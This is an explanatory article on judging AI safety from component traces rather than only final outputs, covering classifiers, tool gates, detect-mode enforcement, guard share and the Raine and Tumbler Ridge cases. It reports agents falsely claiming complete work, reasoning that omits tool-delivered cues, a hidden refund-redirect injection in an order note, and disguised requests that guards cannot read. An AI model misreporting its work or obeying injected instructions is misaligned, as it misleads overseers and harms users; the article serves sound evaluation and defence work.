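# Judging AI Safety from Component Traces or from Final Outputs

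## What does a component trace record that a final output leaves out?

A deployed AI system is usually a language model with ordinary software around it. That software includes classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, tools the model can use, and rules for what happens when a classifier flags something. An evaluator can judge the system's safety by its *final output*, which is what the user or the outside world receives at the end, such as a chatbot's answer. For an agent, a model that works through a task over many steps with tools, the final output may be a finished report or a payment. The evaluator can also read the *component trace*, the software's record of which parts ran on a request, what each one received and what each one decided.

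Most testing of agents has relied on the final output. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual benchmark as a check of the end result against an expected one, followed by a pass rate. This check is easy to run and looks objective, but it gives the same mark to an agent that worked out how to fix a bug and an agent that copied the fix from the project's version history. It also gives the same failing mark to a coding agent that makes a syntax error and one that deletes an entire branch of the code.

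### One request, part by part

Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant that can look up orders and issue refunds. A customer writes that a vase arrived smashed and asks for a refund.

The message first goes to an *input classifier*, a model trained to recognize particular kinds of content. *Content filtering overview*, Microsoft's documentation of the filters on its Azure cloud service, describes classifiers that grade every prompt as safe, low, medium or high for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and optional yes-or-no classifiers that look for attempts to make the model break its rules. The trace can record the category, the grade and whether the service blocked the prompt. Separate classifiers and filters like these are called *guards*. A *safeguard* is anything in the system meant to prevent harm, including guards and the model's own trained tendency to refuse. A safeguard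 *fires* when it returns a positive verdict on an input, whether or not the system acts on it.

A *router* then picks the model that will answer. It might send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one, or send a flagged request to a less capable model, called a *fallback*. Customers can't reliably tell from the reply that this has happened. NVIDIA's *Span Reference*, which lists what the company's NeMo Guardrails library records, has separate fields for the model the application requested and the model that responded.

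The *model* receives the message and proposes to look up the order and refund $40, though it could also have refused. For this step, NVIDIA's library can record token counts, sampling settings and the reason the model stopped generating text. By default it omits the text of the prompt and the reply, which can contain sensitive data, so an evaluator can see that the model replied but can't read the reply.

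Before any money moves, a *tool gate* checks the proposed call. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that an agent's risk lies in a tool call's arguments and downstream effects as well as in the input and output text, so agents need this check. The gate can record the tool's name, the amount, the account and its own verdict. Whether a gate runs depends on configuration. Microsoft offers four checkpoints for agents on its Foundry platform: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the output. But an agent's settings completely replace those of the underlying model. If the agent's settings include no violence check on tool calls, those calls are not scanned for violence, however strict the model's own filter is.

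An *output classifier* grades the reply that the model drafts for the customer, as the input classifier graded the question. *Enforcement* is the rule that turns a verdict into an action: block the reply, reroute the request, warn someone, pass the case to a person, or do nothing. Doing nothing is a standard setting that lets developers see how a filter behaves before they let it block anything. Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls it "detect mode", and its *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* shows a sample record in which a violence filter has "detected" set to true and "action" set to "NONE". Microsoft likewise returns separate "detected" and "filtered" fields for some of its filters.

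At the end, the customer reads that a refund is on its way. If the output classifier had blocked the draft, the customer would have read a stock refusal instead, and an evaluator could easily miss the draft too. With text capture on, NVIDIA's experimental engine records the refusal in the request-level output field, so the evaluator has to get the draft from the separate entry for the model call.

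Sometimes a component does not run. If Azure's filter is down or too slow, the request still completes without filtering. The response carries the ordinary success code, but its field for filter results contains an error message. A harmless reply reads the same whether or not the filter ran.

### Three kinds of evidence under one name

The term *trace* has several meanings in the field. OpenAI's *Trace grading* uses it for the whole log of an agent's decisions, tool calls and reasoning steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses it as a synonym for *transcript*, the sequence of messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results in one run. A transcript can be thousands of steps long and still contain nothing about the input classifier or the router, because these components need not add messages to the conversation. It also mixes text generated by the model with text generated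 by the software, and reading either is different from checking what changed in the world.

Software records an agent's tool use as it happens, and the model does not write those records. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) used such records to check agents' reports of their own work. The researchers asked twelve models to review sets of files small enough for each model to read at once. They counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to it appeared in a tool's results. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. It claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, and in another 213 its report did not mention the gap. A judge model classified the reports, but the file counts came directly from the tool records.

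Those records show that a line of text reached the model, but not whether the model used it. NVIDIA's experimental engine discards every span (the record of one operation) without warning unless the developer separately sets up a tracing component. An empty trace can therefore mean either that no guard ran or that nobody set up tracing.

Many current models write out a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. Because the model composes this text, it may be an incomplete account of how the answer came about. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested how complete it is in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They placed a cue about the user's leanings, such as political ones, either in the user's message or, in identical words, in the result of a tool call. Among answers that followed the cue, they measured how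 often the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer to it. For all 15 open-weight models, this happened less often when the cue came through the tool. The difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The absolute levels depend on which judge model is used to assess the reasoning, though a second judge reproduced the main findings.

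That makes agents harder to oversee, because they take in so much through tools. The reasoning still has some value, though. Kirgis and colleagues observe that intent often appears there before it shows in any action, so a stated plan to deceive deserves attention, although the absence of one proves much less.

An evaluator has to look outside the conversation to learn what changed in the environment. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing claims with outcomes in 9,876 simulated customer-service runs from eight model families. The environment ended in the wrong state in 1,730 runs, and in 616 of those the agent claimed in its closing message that the job was done. Confident closing language also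 swayed judge models that were given the log, and none of the judge set-ups tried on these runs scored above 0.65 at separating false claims of success from true ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A database check also leaves something out. It shows the end state but not how the system got there, and somebody has to specify the right end state beforehand. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed one flight-booking test as written because it had found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better. The software's own records, if complete, are the ones to rely on for establishing which safeguard did what, but the account itself is better evidence of whether the shop's $40 left it.

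### Safeguards and harm

An evaluator who has both the component trace and the final output can sort every request by whether any safeguard was triggered and whether harm reached the final output. The table returns to the shop example with four invented cases.

| | No harm | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| **A safeguard fired** | A user tries to trick the assistant into giving out another customer's address. The input classifier flags the message and the system blocks it. | The assistant's reply contains another customer's address. The output classifier flags it, but the classifier is in detect mode and the reply goes out. |
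| **No safeguard fired** | A thief hides an instruction in an order note: refund this to a different card. Nothing flags it, and the model tries to obey, but the refund tool is offline that day. | The thief tries the same note a day later. Nothing flags it, the tool is working, and the money goes to the thief. |

Someone who tests only final outputs can tell the left-hand column from the right, but can't distinguish the two cases within each column. Both cases on the left count as safe, although the shop was just lucky in the lower one. Both cases on the right count as failures, although they need very different fixes: the leaked address requires a change to one setting, while the stolen refund requires a safeguard that can recognize the attack.

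The standard summary of such a test is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful attempts that end in a harmful final output. If a tester sends the shop's assistant 20 attacks and 3 end in harmful outputs, the rate is 15%, whether safeguards fired on 16 of the other 17 attacks or on only 2.

*ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) counted an attack as successful if a harmless marker phrase appeared in the model's final answer. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 24 of 30 attacks in the user's prompt succeeded (80%), but only 1 of 30 did after the researchers added their own filter. They also ran 90 attacks through tool results and stored memory. None succeeded against GPT-5 on Azure or Claude Sonnet 4.5, even without the researchers' filter, but the reasons differed. Azure's filter stopped 54 of the attacks on GPT-5 and the model resisted the other 36, while Sonnet resisted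 all 90 with no provider's filter in front of it.

A *false positive* occurs when a safeguard flags a harmless request, such as when a violence classifier flags a message about a smashed vase. If customers send 80 harmless messages and the classifier flags 4, its false-positive rate is 5%. These cases are counted in the top-left cell along with the attacks that the safeguards stopped, so a high count there is not by itself a good sign. If the system blocks whatever it flags, a false positive also appears in the final output as a refusal. In detect mode, the customer gets a normal answer and only the trace records the error, which is why AWS recommends that mode for finding false positives before a filter goes live.

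Lowering the attack success rate also tends to raise the false-positive rate. At their highest strength, AWS's content filters block material even when the classifier has low confidence that it is harmful, so they stop more attacks but also more harmless messages. A filter that blocked every message would have an attack success rate of 0% and a false-positive rate of 100%.

The shop can tell from the column totals how many of last week's 20 attacks did damage, but not whether the same attacks would still fail after a change of cloud provider. Which claims about safety require distinguishing between the two cells in a column?

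## How can a safeguard fire and the harm still get through?

A shop's AI assistant leaked a customer's address even though the output classifier flagged the reply. A tester who examined only the classifier would have recorded a success.

### The steps between a flag and a prevented harm

A classifier usually produces a score, such as 0.83 for violence, rather than a yes or no. The score can prevent harm only if it crosses a threshold the developer chose and a rule attaches an action to scores above that threshold. The system must then act before the harm is done, and the action must be strong enough to prevent it. A warning that the user can dismiss often isn't strong enough. Some classifiers only write to a log, so their verdicts can't affect the output.

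The success rates of these steps multiply. As an invented example, suppose that users send a system 1,000 harmful requests and its classifier flags 95% of them. The system blocks 60% of the flagged requests, because the rest score below the blocking threshold or fall in a category that nobody has set to block. If 90% of those blocks come in time, the system blocks 513 of the 1,000 requests in time.

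| Step | Share that passes | Requests still on course to be stopped | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier flags the request | 95% | 950 | 50 |
| A rule turns the flag into a block | 60% | 570 | 380 |
| The block comes in time | 90% | 513 | 57 |

The safeguard stops about 51% of the harmful requests (0.95 × 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.513), though its vendor could truthfully advertise a classifier that works 95% of the time. If users evade one in five of the timely blocks by rewording the request, the share stopped falls to 41%.

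The developer can also use the breakdown to decide what to fix. Acting on 80% of the flags instead of 60% would stop 171 more requests, while a classifier that flags 99% of the requests would stop about 22 more. A developer who knew only that 487 requests got past the safeguard might well retrain the classifier, because it seems to be the part that failed.

The multiplication is valid only if the evaluator measures each share among the requests that passed the previous step. If blocks are slowest on the messages that are hardest to classify, timing measured on easy messages will make blocks look faster than they are. The 487 requests also don't necessarily all cause harm, because the model may refuse some of them itself.

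### Blocking an answer that is already on the screen

Most chatbots *stream* their answers, showing the user text while the model is still producing it. An output classifier needs a stretch of text before it can judge anything. The service can hold each stretch back until the classifier has checked it, which makes the answer appear slowly or in bursts. Or it can show the text immediately and check it at the same time, which keeps the chat smooth but lets some text reach the user before the classifier has judged it. Microsoft and AWS offer developers both modes.

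Suppose a classifier checks an answer in 100-word stretches, and each check takes as long as the model needs to write another 50 words. Dangerous instructions begin at word 210. The classifier starts checking that stretch at word 300 and finishes at word 350, by which time the user has received about 140 words of instructions. The application can then replace the answer with a refusal, but the user may already have read or copied the instructions.

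An evaluator who saves only the final screen will find a refusal and record a safe result. The classifier's log will contain a correct verdict followed by a block. To discover the 140 words, the evaluator has to compare when the service sent each piece of text with when each verdict came back. A late verdict can lead to more damage with agents, since deleting a message does not reverse a payment.

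When a harm builds up over months, a safeguard can have hundreds of chances to act and still act too late or too weakly. This kind of failure is the central allegation in a California lawsuit.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued the company that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* describes in unusual detail what OpenAI's classifiers allegedly recorded. The same figures were in the original complaint, which Hendrix (2025) summarized in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* on the day the family filed it.

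The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image in real time and flagged 377 messages for self-harm. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. They say 181 of the flagged messages scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. A rule that acted only above 90% would have acted far less often than one set at 50%, but still 23 times on a single account.

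The Raines say that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with their son, although the company could end conversations, redirect users and send messages to human reviewers. They point out that ChatGPT refuses to reproduce copyrighted books and refused their son's request for a picture of a public figure. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a refusal can come from the model's training instead of from a classifier with the power to block, and the complaint itself quotes OpenAI explaining that it trains its models to refuse. The company's component records could show whether it had a working block that nobody had connected to self-harm.

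The Raines also argue that the lack of action resulted from OpenAI's policy. Until May 2024, OpenAI's guidelines instructed the model to refuse requests for self-harm content. The Raines allege that the company then replaced that rule with instructions to give users a space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation", but also not to encourage self-harm. One argument for such a policy is that a person who admits to suicidal thoughts and gets a bare refusal may stop mentioning them. But if the Raines are right, the conversations would have continued even if the classifier had worked perfectly.

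According to the Raines, the classifier did not work perfectly. It allegedly gave a self-harm score of 0% to the last photograph their son sent, which showed preparations for his suicide. Months of earlier messages made the photograph's meaning plain, but a classifier that scores each item separately can't take them into account. The Raines allege that OpenAI was also able to analyze whole conversations for signs of crisis.

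When these scores were computed also matters. Any developer can run OpenAI's moderation classifier on saved text, and a score produced after the event shows only that the classifier can recognize such content. The Raines make the stronger claim that the scoring happened live. OpenAI's time-stamped records would be the best evidence of whether it did.

OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. In its filing, which MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) summarized, the company said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quoted OpenAI's argument that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause the death. According to OpenAI, Raine had told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts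 for several years before he first used it. EMARKETER's *OpenAI defends ChatGPT amid lawsuits over mental health harms* reported that the company also blamed "misuse", citing terms that require parental consent for users under 18 and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also said that the family had quoted the chats selectively.

The two sides disagree less about the referrals than these statements suggest. The Raines also describe answers that included crisis resources or gentle suggestions to seek help, but they stress that the conversation then continued. In one exchange, they allege, the model at first resisted and gave crisis resources, then supplied the information after their son offered a different reason for asking. The dispute is therefore largely over whether the referrals were enough, which a count of them can't resolve. If each referral answered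 a different flagged message, a hundred referrals would cover about 27% of the 377 flagged messages.

By the family's count, ChatGPT also mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as their son did. This figure is just as hard to interpret alone, because a mention could be encouragement or one of the referrals to a crisis line.

A verdict on ChatGPT based on a single answer would have depended on which answer was chosen. One of the referrals would have looked like a working safeguard, while an answer from the last night would have looked like a complete failure. Formal tests can have the same limitation. The Raines infer from OpenAI's documentation for a later model, GPT-5, that the company had tested GPT-4o, the model their son used, with single prompts, and that GPT-4o scored 100% on a category covering self-harm instructions. In tests with several rounds of conversation, it scored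 73.5%. If the two tests also used different prompts, conversation length alone does not explain the drop. But on the day the family sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as messages accumulate.

Someone who read only the flags would have seen the weekly number climbing steeply, which no single answer shows, and could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI's software had detected a crisis. But the flags don't distinguish a message that got a referral from one that got harmful advice, and the final photograph would have appeared as a zero. An evaluator would have to put the flags, the answers and any actions in chronological order to judge whether the response became stronger as the danger grew. Even that would not establish whether ChatGPT caused the death, which depends on much more than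 the log.

No trial had tested either side's account by mid-October 2026. In February, Judge Murphy's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped the Raines' suit with other California cases, 12 in all. He paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). That judge, Ethan Schulman, was still approving the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) described four more private suits whose lawyers expected them to join the group, and separate suits by eight state attorneys general, all filed on October 14. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety.

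### The account that OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge attack

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reported that she had described gun violence to the chatbot over several days. An automated system flagged the messages, and about a dozen employees debated whether to take action.

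OpenAI described the events the same way in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. Its software detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police. The company banned the account but did not refer her because, it wrote, "we did not identify credible and imminent planning".

Detection therefore worked, and the flag reached people who could act on it. They banned the user but rejected another action. This case would count as a success in a test of the classifier, or in an audit that covered only whether flags led to enforcement. But the user got around the ban by opening a second account, as OpenAI disclosed in the letter reported in BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*.

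Who decided not to contact the police, and why, is in dispute. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, and Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reported the province's allegation that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that the company's leaders did not follow the advice. More than 30 victims' families and survivors have brought their own cases. OpenAI maintains that the account did not meet its threshold for contacting the police. The remedy is to change the threshold if reviewers applied it correctly, or to change the procedure for deciding if managers overruled reviewers who thought the account met it.

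Software records of the flag and the ban can't settle this. The evaluator would also need a record of what the reviewers could read, which criterion they applied, what they recommended and who made the final decision. That record belongs in the trace just as a classifier's score does, because human review was a component of this system.

OpenAI has since changed its rule. In February it told the Canadian government that it would refer the same account to the police under its new protocols. By the company's description, the same flag on the same messages would now lead to a different action, with no improvement in the classifier. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town in a letter that Fortune (2026) reported in April. Solomon asked experts from the Canadian AI Safety Institute to assess the new protocols, according to The Logic. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, sees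 a gap in the law because restricting who may use chatbots does not settle what a company must do once its systems detect alarming behavior.

It is easy to judge the reviewers too harshly in hindsight, because in June 2025 they knew only what the user had written, not what she would do. To assess their rule fairly, an evaluator would need to know how many other users wrote similar things that year and how many of them went on to hurt anyone. In a case over an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn, according to a filing described in Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It would be harder for the company to claim that it could not have known about Tumbler Ridge, where employees read and debated the messages. Whether it had a duty to warn is a legal question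 that an evaluator cannot settle from logs.

Later reports raise the possibility that ChatGPT's answers were harmful. In September, Mother Jones published what it said were the attacker's conversations, including the chatbot's advice on getting around its own safeguards, though the article does not describe its sources (The Canadian Press, *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general*, 2026). *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) covers further allegations about the months before the attack. If these reports are accurate, the failure went beyond not calling the police. If ChatGPT gave any such answers after June 2025, the ban also did little.

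### The cost of acting on every flag

A company should not act on everything its classifiers flag. Most people who write about violence or suicide are not about to commit either, and a company that reported them all would be running a surveillance system. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* presented the case as a conflict between public safety and protection from corporate and government surveillance. Reviewing flagged conversations and storing the records both intrude on privacy, even if the company never tells the police about them.

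Real threats are also rare, so most flags are false alarms. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a service handles 10 million conversations a day and 100 of them come from people planning violence. A classifier flags 95 of the 100, along with 1% of the harmless conversations, or about 100,000 false alarms a day. Fewer than one flag in a thousand is real. At five minutes per flag, the company would need more than 1,000 reviewers working eight-hour days.

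With a higher threshold, the same classifier might flag only 60 of the 100 real cases and 0.01% of the rest. The daily total would drop to about 1,060 flags, which 11 or 12 reviewers could handle, and nearly 6% of the flags would be real. But 40 dangerous conversations a day would go unflagged instead of 5.

How sure a company should be before it acts depends on the action. Let *p* be the probability that a flag is real, *B* the benefit of acting on a real one and *C* the cost of acting on a false one. Acting does more good than harm, on average, when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when

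*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Showing the details of a support line to someone who doesn't need them does very little harm. If the benefit in a real case is 99 times that harm, the company should show them whenever *p* is above 1%. A police visit to an innocent person does far more harm. If the benefit of a visit in a real case is only four times the harm, *p* has to exceed 20%. In the example, flags at the higher threshold would justify showing the support line but not calling the police. A human reviewer could then pick out the cases that warrant a call to the police.

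The *p* in this formula is the share of such flags that are correct, and a classifier's score may be a poor estimate of it. A message can score 90% because it strongly resembles threats in the classifier's training data, even if nine in ten messages like it come from novelists.

The objection has less force against acting on repeated flags. By the Raines' figures, Adam Raine's account was producing more than 20 flagged messages a week by April 2025. Sending an account to a reviewer at its tenth flag in a week would create much less work than doing so at every flag, and would expose far fewer private conversations. Some novelists' accounts would still be reviewed, but Adam's would have been sent to a reviewer by that April at the latest.

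## When an output is safe, which component made it safe?

Suppose someone asks the shop's assistant for another customer's address and gets a refusal. The shop's own guard or the cloud provider's filter may have blocked the request, or the model may have read it and declined. A tester who counts harmful outputs gives the system the same mark in all three cases, and all three count toward a single published safety score.

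That sum measures how the whole system did on the test. The shop can't tell from it whether its guard is worth paying for, or what will happen when the shop changes its model.

### Counting each component's refusals

The simplest way to divide the credit is the *guard share*, the fraction of a system's refusals that the guard produced:

*guard share* = *guard blocks* / (*guard blocks* + *model refusals*)

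If a tester sends 20 attacks, and the guard blocks 6 and the model refuses 9 of the other 14, the guard share is 6/15, or 40%. The formula leaves out the 5 attacks that neither stopped, so a high share doesn't imply a strong guard. If the guard blocked only one of the 20 attacks and the model refused none, the guard share would be 100% even though 19 attacks got past both.

When a guard blocks an incoming request, the system sends a fixed message instead of calling the model, so the same request can't count as both a guard block and a model refusal. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, used this fact to separate guard blocks from model refusals in several guarded systems. They searched the stored responses for the guard's exact message, then had a judge model identify refusals among the rest. The match has to be exact because a search for similar wording would also find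 the model's own refusals. Any evaluator who has kept the responses can do the same without rerunning the test.

It is harder to tell which component made an output safe when the system has an output guard. The guard may block a draft that was already a refusal, and then only the component trace shows that the model had refused too. The formula also doesn't suit defenses that reword a request before it reaches the model, since they never block anything.

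A block by a provider's filter can easily be mistaken for a refusal by the model. When Zhang and colleagues sent Claude Sonnet 4.6 one kind of disguised request, Anthropic's filter returned an empty reply to between 82% and 93% of the prompts. The scoring software counted empty replies as refusals. That is reasonable for measuring whether harmful output got through, but a reader could wrongly credit the model's training. To measure guard share, the researchers ran open-weight models on their own computers, where no provider's filter could interfere.

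Sometimes the refusal comes from the model grading the responses. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the grading model refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses. Counting those as safe would have lowered the measured attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defense.

An outsider who sees only the replies has more difficulty telling which component made them safe. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Hackett and Garraghan, who distinguished guard blocks from model refusals by their status codes, timing and style, with an accuracy score (F1) of 0.98 out of 1. They first had to probe each system to learn how it responded. The developer, who knows the guard's fixed message, can make the same distinction by searching a file for that message.

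### One guard with three different shares

Zhang and colleagues put WildGuard, an openly available guard, in front of two open-weight models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. They sent each combination 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a public test set, and varied what the guard could read.

| What WildGuard could read | Guard blocks per 100 | Model refusals per 100 | Guard share |
|---|---|---|---|
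| Nothing, because the request came in a form it does not read | 0 | 36 or 91, depending on the model | 0% |
| The disguised request that an attacker would send | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41% to 45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

A results table would list the same guard, models, prompts and judge for all three rows. When WildGuard read the disguised requests, between 25% and 48% of the attacks succeeded. When it read the plain ones, 1% did. A deployed system can't match that 1%, because no attacker sends the guard a plain copy of a disguised request, but a reader of the table would naturally credit better detection. Under the conditions an attacker can create, WildGuard produced fewer than half of the refusals.

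The researchers thought of this analysis after collecting the data, which makes it easier to mistake a coincidence for a pattern. They therefore registered two predictions and tested them on 20 new combinations, and both held. A second round of data collection also gave nearly the same counts. The exact percentages apply only to the guard, models and prompts tested.

### Blind, not inaccurate

WildGuard blocked none of 100 harmful requests, but it blocked all 100 when the same requests came in a form that it reads. To find out what had gone wrong, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with harmless requests, some ordinary and some chosen because they look harmful. They did the same with Llama Guard 3, another widely used guard.

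| Guard | Form of the request | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless but harmful-looking requests blocked | Ordinary harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | One it reads | 100 of 100 | 78 of 100 | 13 of 100 |
| WildGuard | One it does not read | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Llama Guard 3 | One it reads | 81 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Llama Guard 3 | One it does not read | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

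An inaccurate guard makes mistakes that depend on the request, missing some harmful ones and flagging some harmless ones. But in the form they don't read, these two guards each gave the same verdict to all 300 requests, from plainly dangerous to plainly innocent, so their verdicts didn't depend on the content. In the form WildGuard reads, the gap between the shares of harmful and ordinary harmless requests it blocked was 87 points. In the form the guards don't read, the gap was zero for both.

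The right repair depends on whether the guard misjudged the content or never received it. A developer can retrain an inaccurate guard or lower its threshold, but neither helps if the guard never receives the content. In that case, the developer needs a guard with wider coverage. The researchers tested one, and it blocked 99 of the 100 harmful requests in either form. In the form that the other two guards can't read, it also blocked 11 of 100 ordinary harmless requests and 81 of the 100 harmless requests that look harmful, so wider coverage means turning away more legitimate users.

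The researchers could be sure of the diagnosis because they ran the guards themselves and knew what each one received. With another company's guard, a constant verdict strongly suggests the same diagnosis but doesn't prove it. A guard that receives the content but doesn't use it would produce the same zeros, as would a guard that has been switched off. The component trace can distinguish these explanations if it records what reached the guard as well as the verdict.

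On InternVL3-8B, the final outputs showed almost none of this. With the wider guard in front, the system refused all 100 harmful requests in the form that WildGuard can't read, and the guard produced 99 of those refusals. With WildGuard in front, the system refused 91, none of which came from WildGuard.

InternVL3-8B refuses most of these requests on its own, while Pixtral-12B refuses few. With the blind WildGuard in place, attacks succeeded 7% of the time on InternVL3-8B and 59% on Pixtral-12B, compared with 8% and 60% with no guard. A developer who tested the system on InternVL3-8B and then switched to Pixtral-12B would lose most of the protection, even though the guard would behave as before.

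### How a test can flatter a defense

An evaluator can accidentally give a guard the plain request while the model gets the disguised version. A benchmark's records may hold both versions, and test software with only one prompt field cannot mark which one each component should read. The run then finishes without an error. Zhang and colleagues inspected the released code of four other testing tools and a popular benchmark. They found that the design of such code can make this mistake easy, but the only results they could show were inflated by it were their own.

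WildGuard's measured benefit depends heavily on the requests used to test it. Compared with the unguarded models, it cut attack success by 38 to 59 points on plain requests but only 9 to 20 points on disguised ones. Testing with plain requests therefore overstated its benefit by a factor of three to six.

The effect was even greater for ECSO, a defense that prompts the model to check whether its own answer is harmful and, if so, to write another. In one test on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ECSO lowered attack success by 63 points when it had access to the plain request. When it had only what the attacker sent, the reduction was 3 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

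The researchers had expected the plain text to help ECSO recognize harm. To check, they gave the text to one step of the defense at a time, on the two open-weight models. It made no clear difference at the step that judges the answer. At the step that writes the new answer, it lowered attack success for one kind of disguise, by 18 points on one model and 26 on the other, but made no clear difference for a second kind. At that step, the model was responding to a plain request instead of the attack, so ECSO's apparent success at detecting harm was largely the model doing better on an easier input.

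Some defenses pass this check. SemanticSmooth rewords each request in several ways and chooses among the answers by vote. For one kind of disguise, it reduced attack success on InternVL3-8B from 57% to 2% or 3%, regardless of which text the voting step could read. Its protection came from the rewording, which always started from the attacker's version. For the other kind of disguise, 30% or more of the attacks still succeeded, so a defense can pass the check and still be weak.

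### Borrowed safety

The shop can inspect its own guard, but not its cloud provider's filter or the training of the model it rents. Hossain and colleagues use the term *borrowed safety* for protection that a model or provider supplies and the application's developer doesn't control. One example is Azure's filter, which stopped 54 of their 90 tool and memory attacks on GPT-5.

To assign the credit, they read the trace of each run and put it in one of six classes. They checked the classes in this order and stopped at the first match:

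1. The attack's marker phrase appeared in the final answer, so the attack succeeded.
2. One of the researchers' own filters blocked something.
3. The provider's filter stopped a call to the model.
4. A verifier, a separate model that scores intermediate answers for safety, flagged one and the run ended in a refusal.
5. The model that writes the final answer returned the standard refusal.
6. None of these happened, and the system answered safely.

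The researchers report the last three classes together as attacks that the model handled. By that count, Llama-3.1-8B handled all 90 attacks on its own and Qwen3-4B handled 84. The two small models look worse when the classes are reported separately.

| Model, without the researchers' filters | Attack succeeded | Provider's filter | Verifier flagged an answer | Answered safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
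| GPT-5 on Azure | 0 | 54 | 2 | 34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0 | 22 | 68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6 | 0 | 59 | 25 |

The verifier in every run was Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model than Qwen and from a different company. It flagged an answer in 59 of the 84 cases credited to Qwen, so a developer who used Qwen without the verifier might get a worse result. A flag does not prove that the verifier caught an attack, because it also flagged an answer in 6 of the 30 Qwen runs in which nobody attacked the system.

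Azure's filter stopped 60% of the attacks overall, but that average also hides large differences between types of attack. The filter stopped 24 of the 30 attacks through tool results, all 30 of one kind of memory attack, and none of the 30 of a second kind, where GPT-5 was responsible for almost all the safe outcomes.

No attacks on the Llama system succeeded before or after the researchers added their own filters, but once added, the filters stopped all 90. Hossain and colleagues call this *mechanism substitution*: the safety result stays about the same while a different component produces it. On these attacks, the filters moved the protection to a component that the developer controls without making the system measurably safer.

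The order of the checks affects which component gets the credit. If the researchers' filter and Azure's both acted in a run, the rule credits the researchers' filter, even if Azure's acted first. An early block also prevents later components from acting. With the new filters in place, Azure's count on GPT-5 fell from 54 to 22, but that doesn't mean Azure's filter got worse.

Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, draws a distinction missing from the six classes. Han records the traffic between an agent and its model and sorts attacks into four outcomes: the model refuses, the model starts to obey and then stops, the model obeys fully but the agent's software blocks the action, or the attack succeeds. An agent whose model always refuses has an attack success rate of zero, and so does an agent whose model always obeys but whose software always blocks the action. In the second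 agent, one faulty software rule would be enough to let the harm through.

#### What changes when the provider or model changes

A team that moves from GPT-5 on Azure to Qwen or Llama with no provider's filter will see little change if it retests with the tool and memory attacks. Those attacks succeeded 6 times in 90 on Qwen and never on Llama. But attacks placed directly in the user's prompt succeeded in 10 of 30 runs on GPT-5, 24 of 30 on Qwen and 23 of 30 on Llama.

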